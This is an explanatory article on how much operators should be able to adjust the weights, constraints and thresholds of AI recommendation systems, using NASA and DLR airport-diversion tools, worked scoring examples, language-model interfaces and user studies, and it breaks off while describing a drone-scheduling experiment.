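# How much control operators should have over AI recommendation systems

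## What can an operator change in a recommendation system?

A recommendation system is software that proposes or ranks actions for an operator, a trained person who uses it on the job and makes the final decision. It may suggest a diversion airport to a pilot, a course change to a ship's officer or a schedule to someone supervising several drones. Its recommendations depend on its settings, which are the weights, constraints and thresholds inside it. Engineers usually choose these settings long before the operator sees a recommendation. Some designs also let the operator change them, and the people who build and study such systems disagree about how much the operator should be able to change.

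### A medical diversion

If a passenger falls critically ill on a flight over the western United States, the aircraft may have to divert to an airport other than its planned destination. The pilots are responsible for choosing that airport (*Beyond Recommendations*, a 2024 study of AI support for pilots), but they can get help from a dispatcher, the airline employee who plans and follows flights from the ground. Between 2013 and 2017, NASA developed the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP), a research tool that ranks airports for a diverted flight. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that ran at a simulated ground station, where one operator followed up to 30 aircraft and called up the ACFP when one of them needed a new destination.

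The ACFP uses information that the operator would otherwise have to gather by hand. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues list airport weather broadcasts, storm radar, forecasts of icing and turbulence, reports from other pilots, the terrain, the aircraft's position and equipment status, and the characteristics of each runway. The software uses this information to rate candidate airports on a set of factors. The factors cover the flight there, such as distance and weather, and the approach and landing, including crosswind, braking conditions and the number of people living under the approach path, in case the aircraft crashes. The software combines the ratings into one score per airport and ranks the airports by score. A weight is a number that sets how much one factor, such as flying time, counts in the score.

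Weights matter more in the ACFP than in its predecessor, NASA's Emergency Landing Planner. *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations* (Dao, Koltai and colleagues, 2015) explains that the earlier tool, built for damaged aircraft, ranked landing sites by expected loss of life. The ACFP also handles sick passengers and lesser faults. *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming* (Lachter, Brandt and Shively, 2017) lists the criteria added for these cases: medical, maintenance and passenger facilities, and onward connections. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight to give a hospital relative to a connecting flight.

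Brandt and colleagues settled most of this in advance by giving the operator 13 "plays", each for one kind of event. Selecting a play runs the ACFP with weights chosen for that event and opens a checklist that divides the work between operator and software. The weights in a play are a preset, which is a tested group of settings that the operator selects as a whole for one kind of situation. They are also the default for that query, meaning the settings the system uses if the operator changes nothing.

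In the published example, the operator selects the Medical Emergency play, whose preset gives extra weight to the distance to medical facilities and to arrival time. Cheyenne ranks first, with a trauma centre 3 nautical miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is farther from the airport. The preset looks sensible because the patient has to reach a hospital. An operator may still disagree, perhaps because this patient needs to land as soon as possible so that paramedics can board. The screen shows the weights above the table of airports. The operator can raise the weight on arrival time, lower the weight on medical facilities and run the query again, which improves Denver's score. Once the operator and pilot agree on an airport, the operator sends the route to the cockpit and the pilot asks air traffic control for approval.

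### From accepting advice to silencing it

At a minimum, an operator can accept or reject a recommendation. In the earlier version of the ACFP that Sadler and colleagues tested, pilots could take the recommended runway, ask for the software's evaluation of any other, or send the aircraft elsewhere, but they could not change the weights behind the ranking. During preparations for that experiment, two subject experts asked for a version that would let pilots count crosswind, approach weather or airport facilities more heavily, "according to either personal preferences or situational need". Changing the weights may correct the ranking when the situation differs from the one the designers had in mind, but a personal preference may have nothing to do with the flight.

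Choosing a preset gives the operator somewhat more control. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, describes a cockpit tablet application built by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that recommends three airports at a time and has four modes. Medical mode favours a short flight, good weather, available care and a quick transfer to hospital. Technical mode, for a faulty aircraft that can still fly safely for a while, favours suitable approaches, spare runway length and maintenance on the ground. "Land ASAP" mode is for landing as quickly as safety allows, and a general mode with fairly even weights runs in the background during normal flight. The crew identifies the kind of problem, and the application sets the weights accordingly. Niermann and colleagues intend to have the software select the mode itself after a technical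 failure, so the crew would no longer make even that choice in those cases.

A constraint is a condition an option must meet to be recommended, whatever its score. If runway length is only weighted, good weather can make up for a short runway, but a minimum length set as a constraint removes that airport from the list. Operators can request constraints on runway length and distance in the ACFP. In the DLR application, the crew cannot loosen the most important constraints. In every mode, it proposes only airports that allow a landing within the limits set by the aircraft manufacturer, the regulator and the airline. If no airport qualifies, the application lists those with the lowest risk, warns the crew, and lets them decide which limit to exceed.

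Changing the weights gives an operator more control, because they can then build a combination that no designer has tried. The ACFP's sliders allow this, and a crew using the EIAAA can change the priority of its factors. Another DLR prototype, described in *DLR Project NICo* (González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues, 2025), ranks airports on only four criteria: distance, fuel on arrival, crosswind, and the runway left after the aircraft stops. All four count equally by default, but pilots can change their weights.

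A threshold is the value at which a system raises an alert or classes a case as positive. Setting thresholds is the most far-reaching form of control, because they determine whether the operator gets anything to accept or reject. NASA's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018) outlines a ground station in which users define thresholds for risk, delay and fuel. Depending on how a proposed route compares with those thresholds, the software flies it and informs the operator, flies it unless the operator objects, offers a choice of routes, or leaves the whole task to the operator. A generous threshold therefore lets the software act on routes it would otherwise only suggest. If an operator mutes an alert, they receive no warning even when it would have been correct.

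This order is rough. A strict constraint can remove every option from the list, while a small change to a weight may not alter the ranking. All these controls also require software whose factors a person can name. Lachter and colleagues caution that this kind of negotiation may not suit automation without such structure, such as neural networks. A neural network has millions of internal numbers that engineers also call weights, but generally no single one represents flying time.

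### Settings, input data and overrides

Altering the input data can change a ranking just as much as altering the settings, and the two may look alike on a screen. The prototype of González Cabeza and colleagues allows both. Pilots can change the weights of the four criteria on one page, and on another they can correct the wind speed or runway condition, which the software uses to calculate landing distances. A bad weight is harder to catch than a bad wind reading because it expresses a priority. An investigator can call it unwise but cannot disprove it with a measurement, whereas someone at the airport can check whether a runway is wet.

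An operator can also override a recommendation, which means rejecting or altering it without changing the system's settings. An operator who prefers Denver can send the aircraft there, and the next query will run as before. If the operator instead gives more weight to time, the system will recommend the best airport under the new weights, which may be a third airport that nobody had considered. However, changed settings can outlast the case that prompted them. If nobody restores the default, they will affect the advice for a flight to which the original reason does not apply.

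### The dispute over control

One argument for adjustable settings is that designers cannot foresee every situation. Lachter and colleagues call automation brittle because it works well across a range of situations but needs a person at the edges of that range. Most of the pilots Sadler and colleagues interviewed had no general strategy for emergency diversions, because each decision depends on the situation. If experienced captains cannot state a general rule, a short list of presets is unlikely to capture one. Dao and colleagues write that recommendation systems in general offer several options so that people can use information the algorithm lacks. Lachter and colleagues also expect operators who negotiate with the software to keep better situation awareness, meaning a better grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

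One argument for operator control rests on situational authority, the right of the person facing a situation to decide what to do, because that person knows the details and is responsible for the result. A captain exercises this right by rejecting the top-ranked airport after hearing from the cabin that the patient has stopped breathing. It is less clear whether the right extends to the system's settings. Pilots already make the final decision on where to land, and they could keep that authority without being able to change any settings.

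The case against letting operators set the weights is that they may bias the result, knowingly or not. According to DLR's *Hawkeye*, which describes a project that is now developing the EIAAA further, crews under time pressure often resort to nearby or familiar airports even though better ones may exist. DLR gives no figures for how often this happens, and it is promoting a remedy. Niermann and colleagues report that pilots favoured airports within about 30 degrees either side of their direction of flight, although the best one may lie behind them. An operator with such a bias could build it into the weights without noticing. An operator could also do this deliberately, raising the weight on distance until the familiar airport heads the list. This is manipulation, which means changing settings or inputs to obtain an answer chosen in advance. Unlike an override, it makes the choice appear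 to have come from the software.

Locked settings prevent that, but they still reflect somebody's judgement. Niermann and colleagues developed their four modes in workshops with professional pilots, and the EIAAA gives priority to airports ahead of the aircraft, with good reason, since the aircraft keeps flying while the crew deliberates. Still, a default can build in the habits of the people its designers consulted, and every crew then inherits those habits.

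Both camps also have to account for how people respond to automated advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to take its absence as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking other evidence. For example, a dispatcher might accept the top-ranked airport without listening to the broadcast that reports its runway closed. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms people, especially after seeing it err. A pilot might ignore the tool for months after one poor suggestion, even though its choices are better on average than the pilot's own. The same person can show both tendencies, and Sadler and colleagues describe operators who expect too much of a system, see it fall short and then stop relying on it. Adjustable settings might help with either problem by giving operators a reason to look at the factors behind a ranking and a way to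 fix a bad one. They might also make automation bias worse if operators trust a ranking more because they have just tuned it.

### Who holds the control, and when

The person who enters a setting may not be the person who chose it. Airliners have long had a control called the cost index, the ratio of the cost of flying time to the cost of fuel. The flight computer uses it to work out speeds, with a low value saving fuel and a high one saving time. *Fuel Conservation Strategies* (Roberson, 2007), published in Boeing's technical magazine, explains that the crew enters a number the airline has calculated. According to Jeppesen (2026), which sells flight-planning software and has an interest in finding the practice crude, most airlines use one fixed figure for the whole fleet, which takes no account of the particular aircraft, its weight that day or the temperature at altitude.

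Control over a diversion tool can be split the same way. The manufacturer may set the limits of safe landing, the airline may add its own rules and choose the presets, and the dispatcher or pilot may adjust what remains. In Brandt and colleagues' simulation, the weights were at the ground station, but the team later moved some of its tools to a tablet for the pilot to use on the flight deck. When two people share control, their settings may differ. González Cabeza and colleagues gave each pilot a separate tablet and did not synchronise them, so a captain and first officer with different weights could have been discussing different rankings.

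Timing may matter as much as rank. Niermann and colleagues cite simulator research in which choosing an alternate airport took up to 20 minutes. An aircraft cruising at 450 knots covers 150 nautical miles in that time, so airports that were within reach at the start may no longer be. Adjusting sliders uses up some of the same time. Lachter and colleagues accept that negotiating over weights may not suit urgent situations, and they value plays partly because these move the negotiation to calmer periods. The thresholds in NASA's 2018 outline are also agreed beforehand. The EIAAA's background mode lets crews compare its ranking with their own judgement on an ordinary flight, when they have attention to spare. Pilots in DLR's workshops said that workload is always high in an urgent landing and that some of the crew may be barely able to act.

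## How does a change of settings change the recommendation?

The usual way to turn an airport's ratings into one score is a weighted sum. The software gives every option a value on each factor, here from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). It multiplies each value by the weight on that factor and adds the results:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here v₁ is the option's value on factor 1 and w₁ is the weight on that factor. The option with the highest score ranks first. Since the weights add to 1, when an operator raises one weight, either the operator or the software must lower another.

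### A worked example

In this invented example, an aircraft with a seriously ill passenger can reach three airports. A is the closest but has only a small clinic. B is farther away but has an excellent hospital and a decent runway. C is fairly close and has a good hospital, but its runway is short and wet.

| Airport | Time | Medical care | Landing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
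| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Suppose the preset for medical emergencies weights time at 0.35, medical care at 0.45 and landing safety at 0.20. B then scores (0.35 × 0.6) + (0.45 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 0.7) = 0.755 and comes first. The next table compares this preset with two sets of weights an operator might enter instead.

| Weights (time, medical care, landing safety) | A | B | C | Recommended |
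|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.45, 0.20 | 0.610 | 0.755 | 0.700 | B |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.760 | 0.680 | 0.700 | A |
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.740 | 0.775 | C |

If the operator sets the weight on time to 0.60, the system recommends A. That is defensible if minutes matter most, for instance because paramedics can meet the aircraft and start treatment there. If the operator cuts the weight on landing safety to 0.05, the system recommends C, which has the least safe landing of the three. The operator may only have wanted a faster arrival and taken the extra weight from landing safety because it seemed least relevant to a sick passenger.

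An operator can even end up with C without adjusting the safety weight themselves. Suppose they raise the weight on time and the software shrinks the other two in proportion, so that the total stays at 1. B ranks first until the weight on time reaches about 0.49, C ranks first between about 0.49 and 0.66, and A ranks first above that. A moderate increase in the weight on time therefore makes the system recommend a more dangerous landing than either no increase or a large one, and the operator would have no reason to expect this from the slider.

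C can win only if the weight on landing safety is below 3/16, or 0.1875. Let t, m and s be the weights on time, medical care and landing safety, which sum to 1. C is better than B by 0.2 on time but worse by 0.1 on medical care and 0.4 on safety, so it beats B when 0.2t − 0.1m − 0.4s > 0. Similarly, it beats A when −0.1t + 0.5m − 0.5s > 0. Replacing m with 1 − t − s turns these conditions into t > 1/3 + s and t < 5/6 − 5s/3. Both can hold only if 1/3 + s < 5/6 − 5s/3, which simplifies to s < 3/16.

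Small changes to the weights can also reverse a ranking. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a UK government guide to comparing policy options, gives an example with four criteria. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15%, Option A beats Option C by 85 points to 78.5. Moving five percentage points from each of two criteria to the heaviest one puts C ahead, by 83 to 82.5. The guide recommends testing a ranking this way before relying on it. If the result is unclear, it suggests further discussion among the people involved, which a crew choosing an airport may not have time for.

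### Minimum weights and constraints

A designer who saw C come first might forbid any safety weight below 0.20. That works for these three airports, because C needs a safety weight below 0.1875 to win, but it may fail on the next flight. An airport D with values of 0.95 for time, 0.95 for medical care and the same poor 0.3 for landing safety would score 0.820 under the original preset, which already has 0.20 on safety, and would beat B. To keep D from beating both A and B under every possible setting, the minimum would have to be about 0.37, and another airport would need a different minimum.

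A constraint requiring a landing value of at least 0.5 removes both C and D, whatever the weights. Under the UK guide, analysts first drop any option that fails a minimum standard, then use weights to compare the rest.

The drawback of a constraint is that it excludes an airport scoring 0.49 but keeps one scoring 0.50 without any penalty, although a pilot would not notice the difference between the two landings. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) describes a softer method, in which the software multiplies an option's weighted sum by a penalty factor between 0 and 1 if the option breaks a limit. With a factor of 0.6, D's score falls from 0.820 to 0.492, well below B's. With a factor of 0.95, it falls only to 0.779, and D still wins. Somebody therefore has to choose the penalty factor as well, and a weak penalty protects much less than a constraint does.

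### Choices that no weights can produce

Some reasonable options never win, whatever weights the operator sets. Suppose three airports have values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on time and medical care. If the weight on time is w and the weight on medical care is 1 − w, the airports score w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced airport never wins. Many people would still prefer it to an airport with no medical care or one at the limit of the aircraft's range.

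The formula rejects the balanced option even though all three options are efficient, meaning that no available alternative is better on one factor without being worse on another. Weighted sums can find every efficient option if, on a graph, the best attainable combinations form a curve that bulges outward. If the curve bends inward, only the extremes at its two ends can win, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), on the design of structures, adds that many applications lack the outward bulge. A handful of airports gives separate points instead of a curve, and a good compromise among them may not lie far enough out for a weighted sum to select it.

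As the operator moves the slider from medical care towards time, one extreme option stays on top until the weights are equal, and then the other replaces it. The operator might conclude that no compromise exists. Requiring at least 0.4 on both factors would reveal one, since only the balanced option passes. The operator could also set a target, such as 0.6 on each factor, and have the software find the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The balanced option misses by 0.15 and the extremes by 0.6. Ceyhan (2026) writes in *ParetoChat*, which describes a chat interface for planning software at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, that suitable target-based formulas can reach every efficient option. Ceyhan adds that people often find targets easier to interpret than abstract weights.

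### What a weight means

The effect of a weight depends on how the system converts minutes, miles or runway lengths into values. A common method gives the best available option a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. Suppose the weight on time is 0.35. If the candidate airports range from 10 to 50 minutes away, each minute is worth 0.00875 points. If they range from 20 to 24 minutes away, each minute is worth ten times as much, even though the slider is in the same position.

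This method can also let an irrelevant airport decide the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that time and medical care each have a weight of 0.5. Airport P is 20 minutes away with a medical value of 0.4, and Q is 24 minutes away with a medical value of 0.8. With only these two on the list, P gets 1 for time and Q gets 0, so P wins by 0.70 to 0.40. If the list also includes R, which is 60 minutes away and has almost no medical care, the time scale runs from 20 to 60 minutes instead of 20 to 24. Q's time value rises to 0.9, and Q beats P by 0.85 to 0.70, even though the weights are the same and R is worse than both on time and medical care. A fixed scale, on which 20 minutes always has the same value, avoids this.

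The UK guide therefore warns against setting weights by importance alone. In its example, a family choosing a car cares a great deal about safety, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it does little to separate them. In the guide's method, swing weighting, each factor's weight depends on how much the difference between the best and worst options on that factor matters. A pilot who raises the weight on landing safety because it is vital is weighting by importance alone. This is harmless if all the runways are good, but it may leave too little weight for the factors on which the airports differ.

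Operators need real units to judge such differences. Brandt and colleagues replaced many of the ACFP's internal scores on the screen with measures such as nautical miles, which helps a dispatcher compare airports. The screen does not show how many extra miles a better hospital offsets in the software's calculation. That depends on both the weights and the hidden conversion to scores.

Even on a fixed scale, moving a slider by equal amounts may not change the plan by equal amounts. Ceyhan gives figures from a snapshot of one city with 349 orders and 284 couriers. With equal weights on all three factors, the plan required a total of 340 minutes of travel to pickups and 166 minutes of late delivery. Weighting short pickups nearly 5 to 1 over punctual delivery saved 33 minutes of travel and added 64 minutes of lateness. Raising the ratio to 10 to 1 saved only 21 more minutes of travel and added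 another 138 minutes of lateness. The figures are rough because the planning software does not guarantee the best plan for given weights, but a manager who judged the second step by the first would have badly underestimated the added lateness.

### Missed alerts and false ones

The system calculates a score and then compares it with a threshold. Changing the threshold changes which mistakes the system makes, but not how well it tells danger from safety.

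In an invented example, a tool estimates the risk that a plane will run off the end of the runway, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 1,000 planned landings, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe.

| Alert threshold | Dangerous landings caught | Dangerous landings missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 98 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 6 | 14 |

At a threshold of 0.3, about one alert in six is correct, which crews may find tiresome. At 0.7, half are correct. The higher threshold removes 84 false alerts but misses five more dangers, which is about 17 fewer false alerts for each extra miss. The person setting the threshold has to judge whether a missed danger is worse than 17 needless warnings, and should keep the lower threshold if they think it is.

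The right threshold may also differ between airports. If operators use the same tool at an airport with long, dry runways, where only 2 landings in 1,000 are dangerous, a threshold of 0.3 still produces about 100 false alerts but at most two correct ones. An operator there has a good reason to raise the threshold, and to restore it before landing on a shorter runway.

### When the system has learned its own rules

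In all these examples, engineers wrote a formula that an operator can follow. A learned model, such as a neural network, finds its own formula by fitting past cases. An operator can't interpret its internal numbers, so the controls have to be outside the model. The operator can change the threshold at which the model's output triggers an alert, or apply a constraint that removes options before or after the model ranks them.

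In *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025), the basic score of a social media or film recommender is also a weighted sum, but most of the values are predictions by learned models, such as the chance that a user will like or share an item. Companies usually set these weights by trying different versions on their users. *CTRL-Rec* adds a term for how well an item fits a request the user has typed. To predict that fit quickly, Carroll and colleagues had a language model judge films against simulated requests and trained a smaller system on 220,000 of its judgements.

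Scaling the scores remains a problem. Adding the two scores worked badly, probably because their values had very different distributions, so the team ranked the films by each score separately and combined the ranks. They then tested the system on 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, with a weight of 0.995 on the request. In their written formula, the ordinary score, which is based on the user's past ratings, has an implicit weight of 1, which would make the two weights about equal. If the weights instead add to 1, as the team's talk of interpolation suggests, past ratings counted for almost nothing. A user who set a slider to 0.995 could therefore get either result, depending on the formula.

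The participants rated their control at 5.4 out of 7, versus 4.4 with only genre and decade filters, but they did not mark a significantly larger share of the recommended films as interesting. A sense of control is a sensible goal when someone is choosing a film to watch, because the user judges whether the choice was good. It is weaker evidence that a diversion tool works well, because an operator may feel in control of a bad ranking.

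### Control by written instruction

A language model lets the operator change the settings with a sentence instead of the slider. Aircraft makers are interested in language models. Airbus (2026) announced a partnership with the French company Mistral AI that extends "from initial design to on-board capabilities", and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* lists help for pilots among the partnership's early aims. Mobility Engineering's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026) describes Airbus's cockpit technology as still in research and far from certification.

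*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), a prototype from Stanford, shows how such an assistant might work. It connects OpenAI's GPT-4o to a flight simulator. When a warning sounds or the pilot asks a question, the software collects the flight data, the weather and runways at nearby airports, and the ten most relevant passages from the aircraft's documents, and the model then writes its advice. In a scenario with a suspected fuel leak, it listed diversion airports in order of priority, and the pilot could ask follow-up questions. All three professional pilots who tried the system singled out its ability to assess nearby airports.

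That system has no equivalent of a weight of 0.45 on medical care, so a pilot who wants medical care to count for more has to say so and check the advice that results. Schlichting and colleagues collected opinions on the advice but did not measure how much a change of wording alters the ranking.

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested whether film recommendations change in response to written requests. The researchers added sentences to written user profiles, asking for more or less of a genre or of content such as a dog's death. They then measured the chance that a film with that feature ranked above one without it. Requests for more raised this chance for 89 of 94 features, and requests for less lowered it for 76. The average shifts were small, at about 5 and 3 percentage points respectively. These counts exclude 53 content warnings for which the model often refused or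 misread the request.

One of the ranking methods, which compared the text of the profile with the description of each film, showed users more of something when they asked for less of it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a subject, even a negative one, made the profile resemble descriptions of films about it. With a similar method, "avoid airports with strong crosswinds" could move those airports up the list.

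In the better method, a language model scored each film. It often interpreted the request correctly but lacked information about which films had the feature in question, so wording was not the main obstacle. When the researchers supplied that information, the average shifts grew to 13 percentage points for "more" and 17 for "less". Missing information should be less of a problem for an airport tool, which would have runway lengths and hospital distances in its database. Zhou and colleagues also used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and larger models contain more information.

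More detailed instructions do not necessarily give more control. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of prompt (written instructions) across nine models acting as controllers. The choice of prompt had a limited effect, and more detailed prompts produced speech less like a human controller's than less detailed ones did. This suggests that adding conditions to a prompt is a poor substitute for a constraint, although the measure compares wording and does not show that the decisions were worse.

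Instructions may also have unintended effects. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used models' travel choices to estimate how much they would pay for particular features, and so how heavily they weighted each one. Hints that the user might like expensive options pushed these amounts to extremes, and positive descriptions of a feature raised them. Some models favoured options by their place in the list, or decided on a single feature as if an operator had given it a weight of 1.

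A language model's output can also vary when nobody changes anything. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergency tasks in simulated light aircraft, running each task three times. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, completed the procedure safely in 72.6% of runs but succeeded in all three runs on only 53.4% of tasks, so on some tasks it succeeded in one run and failed in another. The models had to work without the aircraft's checklists, which a real cockpit tool would presumably supply. Still, this variation makes control harder, because an operator who rewords a request and gets a different airport cannot tell from one attempt whether the new wording caused the change. A weighted sum, by contrast, always gives the same ranking for the same inputs and weights.

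Ceyhan's ParetoChat combines the two approaches. A language model translates the request into weights, priorities, targets or limits, and ordinary planning software does the calculation. The user sees both the result and the translation, which makes errors visible. In the courier example, "Now minimize delivery delay" became a strict order of priority, in which the software reduces delay as far as it can before adjusting for anything else. "Now minimize pickup duration" became weights of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, which still allow some trade-offs between factors. The requests have the same form, and a user who saw only the resulting plans could not have known that the software treated them differently.

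Ceyhan also tested the interface on standard mathematical problems, with another language model simulating a user who could learn its own hidden preferences only by rating the solutions it saw. On problems with three factors and linear preferences, the simulated user found the best solution in only 1 of 30 sessions, though on average its final solution was within about 4% of the best, measured against the range between the best and worst efficient solutions. With a minimum of 15 rounds, it found the best solution in 9 of 30 sessions, but the software's running time rose from under 5 minutes per session to about 11. That is fast enough for a manager adjusting the next day's delivery plan but may be too slow for a crew looking for a runway.

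Conversation also seems to help less as decisions become more complex. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chat interface or a dashboard of charts and tables. Chat reduced reported mental workload overall and was faster on the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as tasks required combining more information. Neither interface was consistently more accurate. The participants looked up and compared data but did not change settings. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two interfaces, which in a diversion tool would mean keeping the airports and their weights on the screen while the pilot asks for changes in words.

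## What happened when pilots and vehicle operators were given the controls?

Only experiments can show whether people make helpful changes when they can adjust the weights a system uses to rank its recommendations. The cleanest experiment would give everyone the same software, lock the settings for some people and compare the two groups' decisions, but researchers have rarely run it. NASA gave adjustable weights to working dispatchers and airline pilots, but it added several other features at the same time. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came closer to testing the effect of the controls alone, though its participants were students and researchers supervising simulated drones.

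### Dispatchers and the ACFP

NASA's ground station had adjustable weights even before it had plays. *Human-Automation Teaming* (Battiste, Lachter and colleagues) describes a trial of that earlier version. Five dispatchers and five airline pilots each worked two one-hour scenarios, with about six diversions in each. The participants found the ACFP useful but had trouble with its risk ratings. One of them said "I was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing" and described relying on personal judgement instead. Being able to change the weights evidently did not help someone who could not tell how the software was using them.

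The next version displayed the weights and the factors behind each ranking. Brandt and colleagues tested it with four dispatchers and two pilots. After about three and a half hours of training, each person worked one 50-minute scenario with the new features, which were a table of factors, sliders for the weights and an electronic checklist. They worked another 50-minute scenario without these features, seeing only the ranked airports and using a paper checklist. The order varied between participants, and plays were available in both scenarios.

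Participants' confidence that they had chosen appropriate diversions averaged 7.83 with the new features and 6.33 without, on a scale from 1 to 9. This is the only statistically significant difference among the five comparisons that Brandt and colleagues report from these questionnaires, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Agreement that the software's recommendations were acceptable rose from 5.33 to 6.67, but with six participants chance could easily explain that. Willingness to rely on the ACFP without hesitation rose only slightly, from 5.17 to 5.67. Participants were more confident in their decisions with the new features, but the questionnaires did not measure whether those decisions were better.

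All six participants preferred the new version when they compared the two directly. They liked the sliders and everything that came with them, rating the weights 8.33 out of 9 for usefulness in diversion decisions and the electronic checklist 8.67 for how much they liked it.

*Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, by Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, reports what the same six people did during the scenarios. Cameras on the displays recorded where the operators looked, and the team timed each flight plan change that had a clear start and end. In the table below, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the new features had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

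| Average seconds per flight-plan change | With new features | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 101.2 | 63.7 | 0.026 |
| Looking at the ACFP | 53.6 | 27.5 | 0.009 |
| Looking at the traffic map | 38.0 | 20.7 | 0.10 |
| Looking at other displays | 9.6 | 15.5 | 0.06 |

The new features added about 37 seconds to each change. A cruising airliner covers nearly 5 nautical miles in that time, which matters little in most diversions but more with a fire on board. Moving the sliders accounts for only part of the delay. When operators left the sliders alone, they still looked at the ACFP for 41.9 seconds, so reading the table probably took up about half of the extra time on that screen.

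The extra time would be worthwhile if it led to better decisions, but Strybel and colleagues leave that question open. Operators rated their workload lower with the new features, even though each decision took longer. They also tended to spend less time on the other displays, such as airport charts and flight instruments. The team had treated time on those displays as a possible sign that operators were checking the software's advice, so operators may have checked it less, or the table may already have had what they needed.

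Use of the sliders varied with the event. After a fire in the lavatory, five of the six participants changed the weight on distance, presumably to favour closer airports. Two participants changed weights for bad weather at the destination, one did so for a fire in the wheel well, and one did so for the medical emergency. The published table lists no changes for the other four kinds of event, which included an open cargo door and a failed weather radar. If five out of six people correct the same weight, the preset for that event is probably wrong, and engineers could fix it for everyone. Until then, operators can use the sliders to work around the fault, and engineers could use a record of slider changes to find presets that may need fixing.

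### The same tools in the cockpit

NASA's researchers then put the tools on a tablet and installed it in a Boeing 737 simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew three short flights with the new features and three without, dealing with problems of low, medium and high severity. Actors played the dispatchers and air traffic controllers. Battiste and colleagues reported in 2018 that the pilots significantly preferred the new features, but that their ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust did not differ with or without them.

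The summary of the same paper is more favourable. According to it, pilots reported a lower workload, and the features increase trust when trust is appropriate and reduce it when it is not. Pilots may well have described their workload as lower when they compared the two versions at the end of the day, but the questionnaires they completed after each flight showed no significant difference in workload. The trust ratings from the cockpit do not support the claim about trust. A study of 12 people can easily miss a moderate effect, so these results do not rule out a benefit.

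Records of the same flights show that many pilots barely used the sliders. Five of the 12 never moved one, and two more used them on only one flight. The pilots had received little training with the tools, and some asked for clearer labels on the sliders. In the most severe events, which included medical emergencies and wheel-well fires, four pilots accepted the top-ranked airport with the new features, compared with six without them. Four pilots with sliders rejected every airport on the list, compared with three without. Those four had good reason to change the weights and ask again, but they either didn't try or didn't like the result.

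The delay seen at the ground station did not recur. Pilots resolved the problems in about the same time under both conditions. With the new features, they spent more of that time on the tablet (47% versus 34%) and less on paper documents (10% versus 18%), largely because the checklist had moved from paper to the screen. In that condition, pilots who spent a larger share of their time on the tablet reported a lower workload. The tablet may have made their work easier, or pilots with less to do may have had more time to look at it.

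Neither the ground-station study nor the cockpit study isolates the effect of the adjustable weights, because participants received a table of reasons and an electronic checklist at the same time. The tools also accepted voice commands, apparently in both conditions. The exact set of added features is uncertain, because Brandt and colleagues write that explanations of the recommended airport appeared on the map in both conditions at the ground station, whereas Strybel and colleagues list them only among the new features. A third condition with the table and the checklist but locked weights would have separated the value of seeing the weights from the value of changing them.

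### A direct test with simulated drones

Clare, Cummings and colleagues published such a comparison in 2012, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. An objective function is the formula a planner uses to score possible plans, like the weighted sum that ranks airports. Clare and colleagues studied what happens when an operator can change that formula during a mission, while targets move and orders change.

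Thirty students and researchers, with an average age of 21, each supervised four simulated vehicles, including two search drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. The vehicles searched an area for ten hidden targets and tracked the ones they found. The operator identified each target as hostile, friendly or unknown and had to approve every missile launch. Software divided the remaining work among the vehicles through a kind of auction, in which each vehicle bid for the tasks that would most improve its own plan. When the software found a schedule that it scored at least 5% better than the current one, it alerted the operator, who could accept, reject or modify the proposal. Operators could influence the schedule by creating tasks and, in two of the three groups, by changing the planner's priorities, but they could not give orders to a single vehicle.

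Each group had ten people and a different version of the planner. The fixed version was designed to assign as many tasks as possible, with more credit for important ones, while keeping travel between them short. The other two versions offered five priorities: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One group could select only one priority at a time, while the other could select any combination. Selected priorities had a weight of 1 and unselected ones 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected so that the planner would not schedule an attack without the operator's permission.

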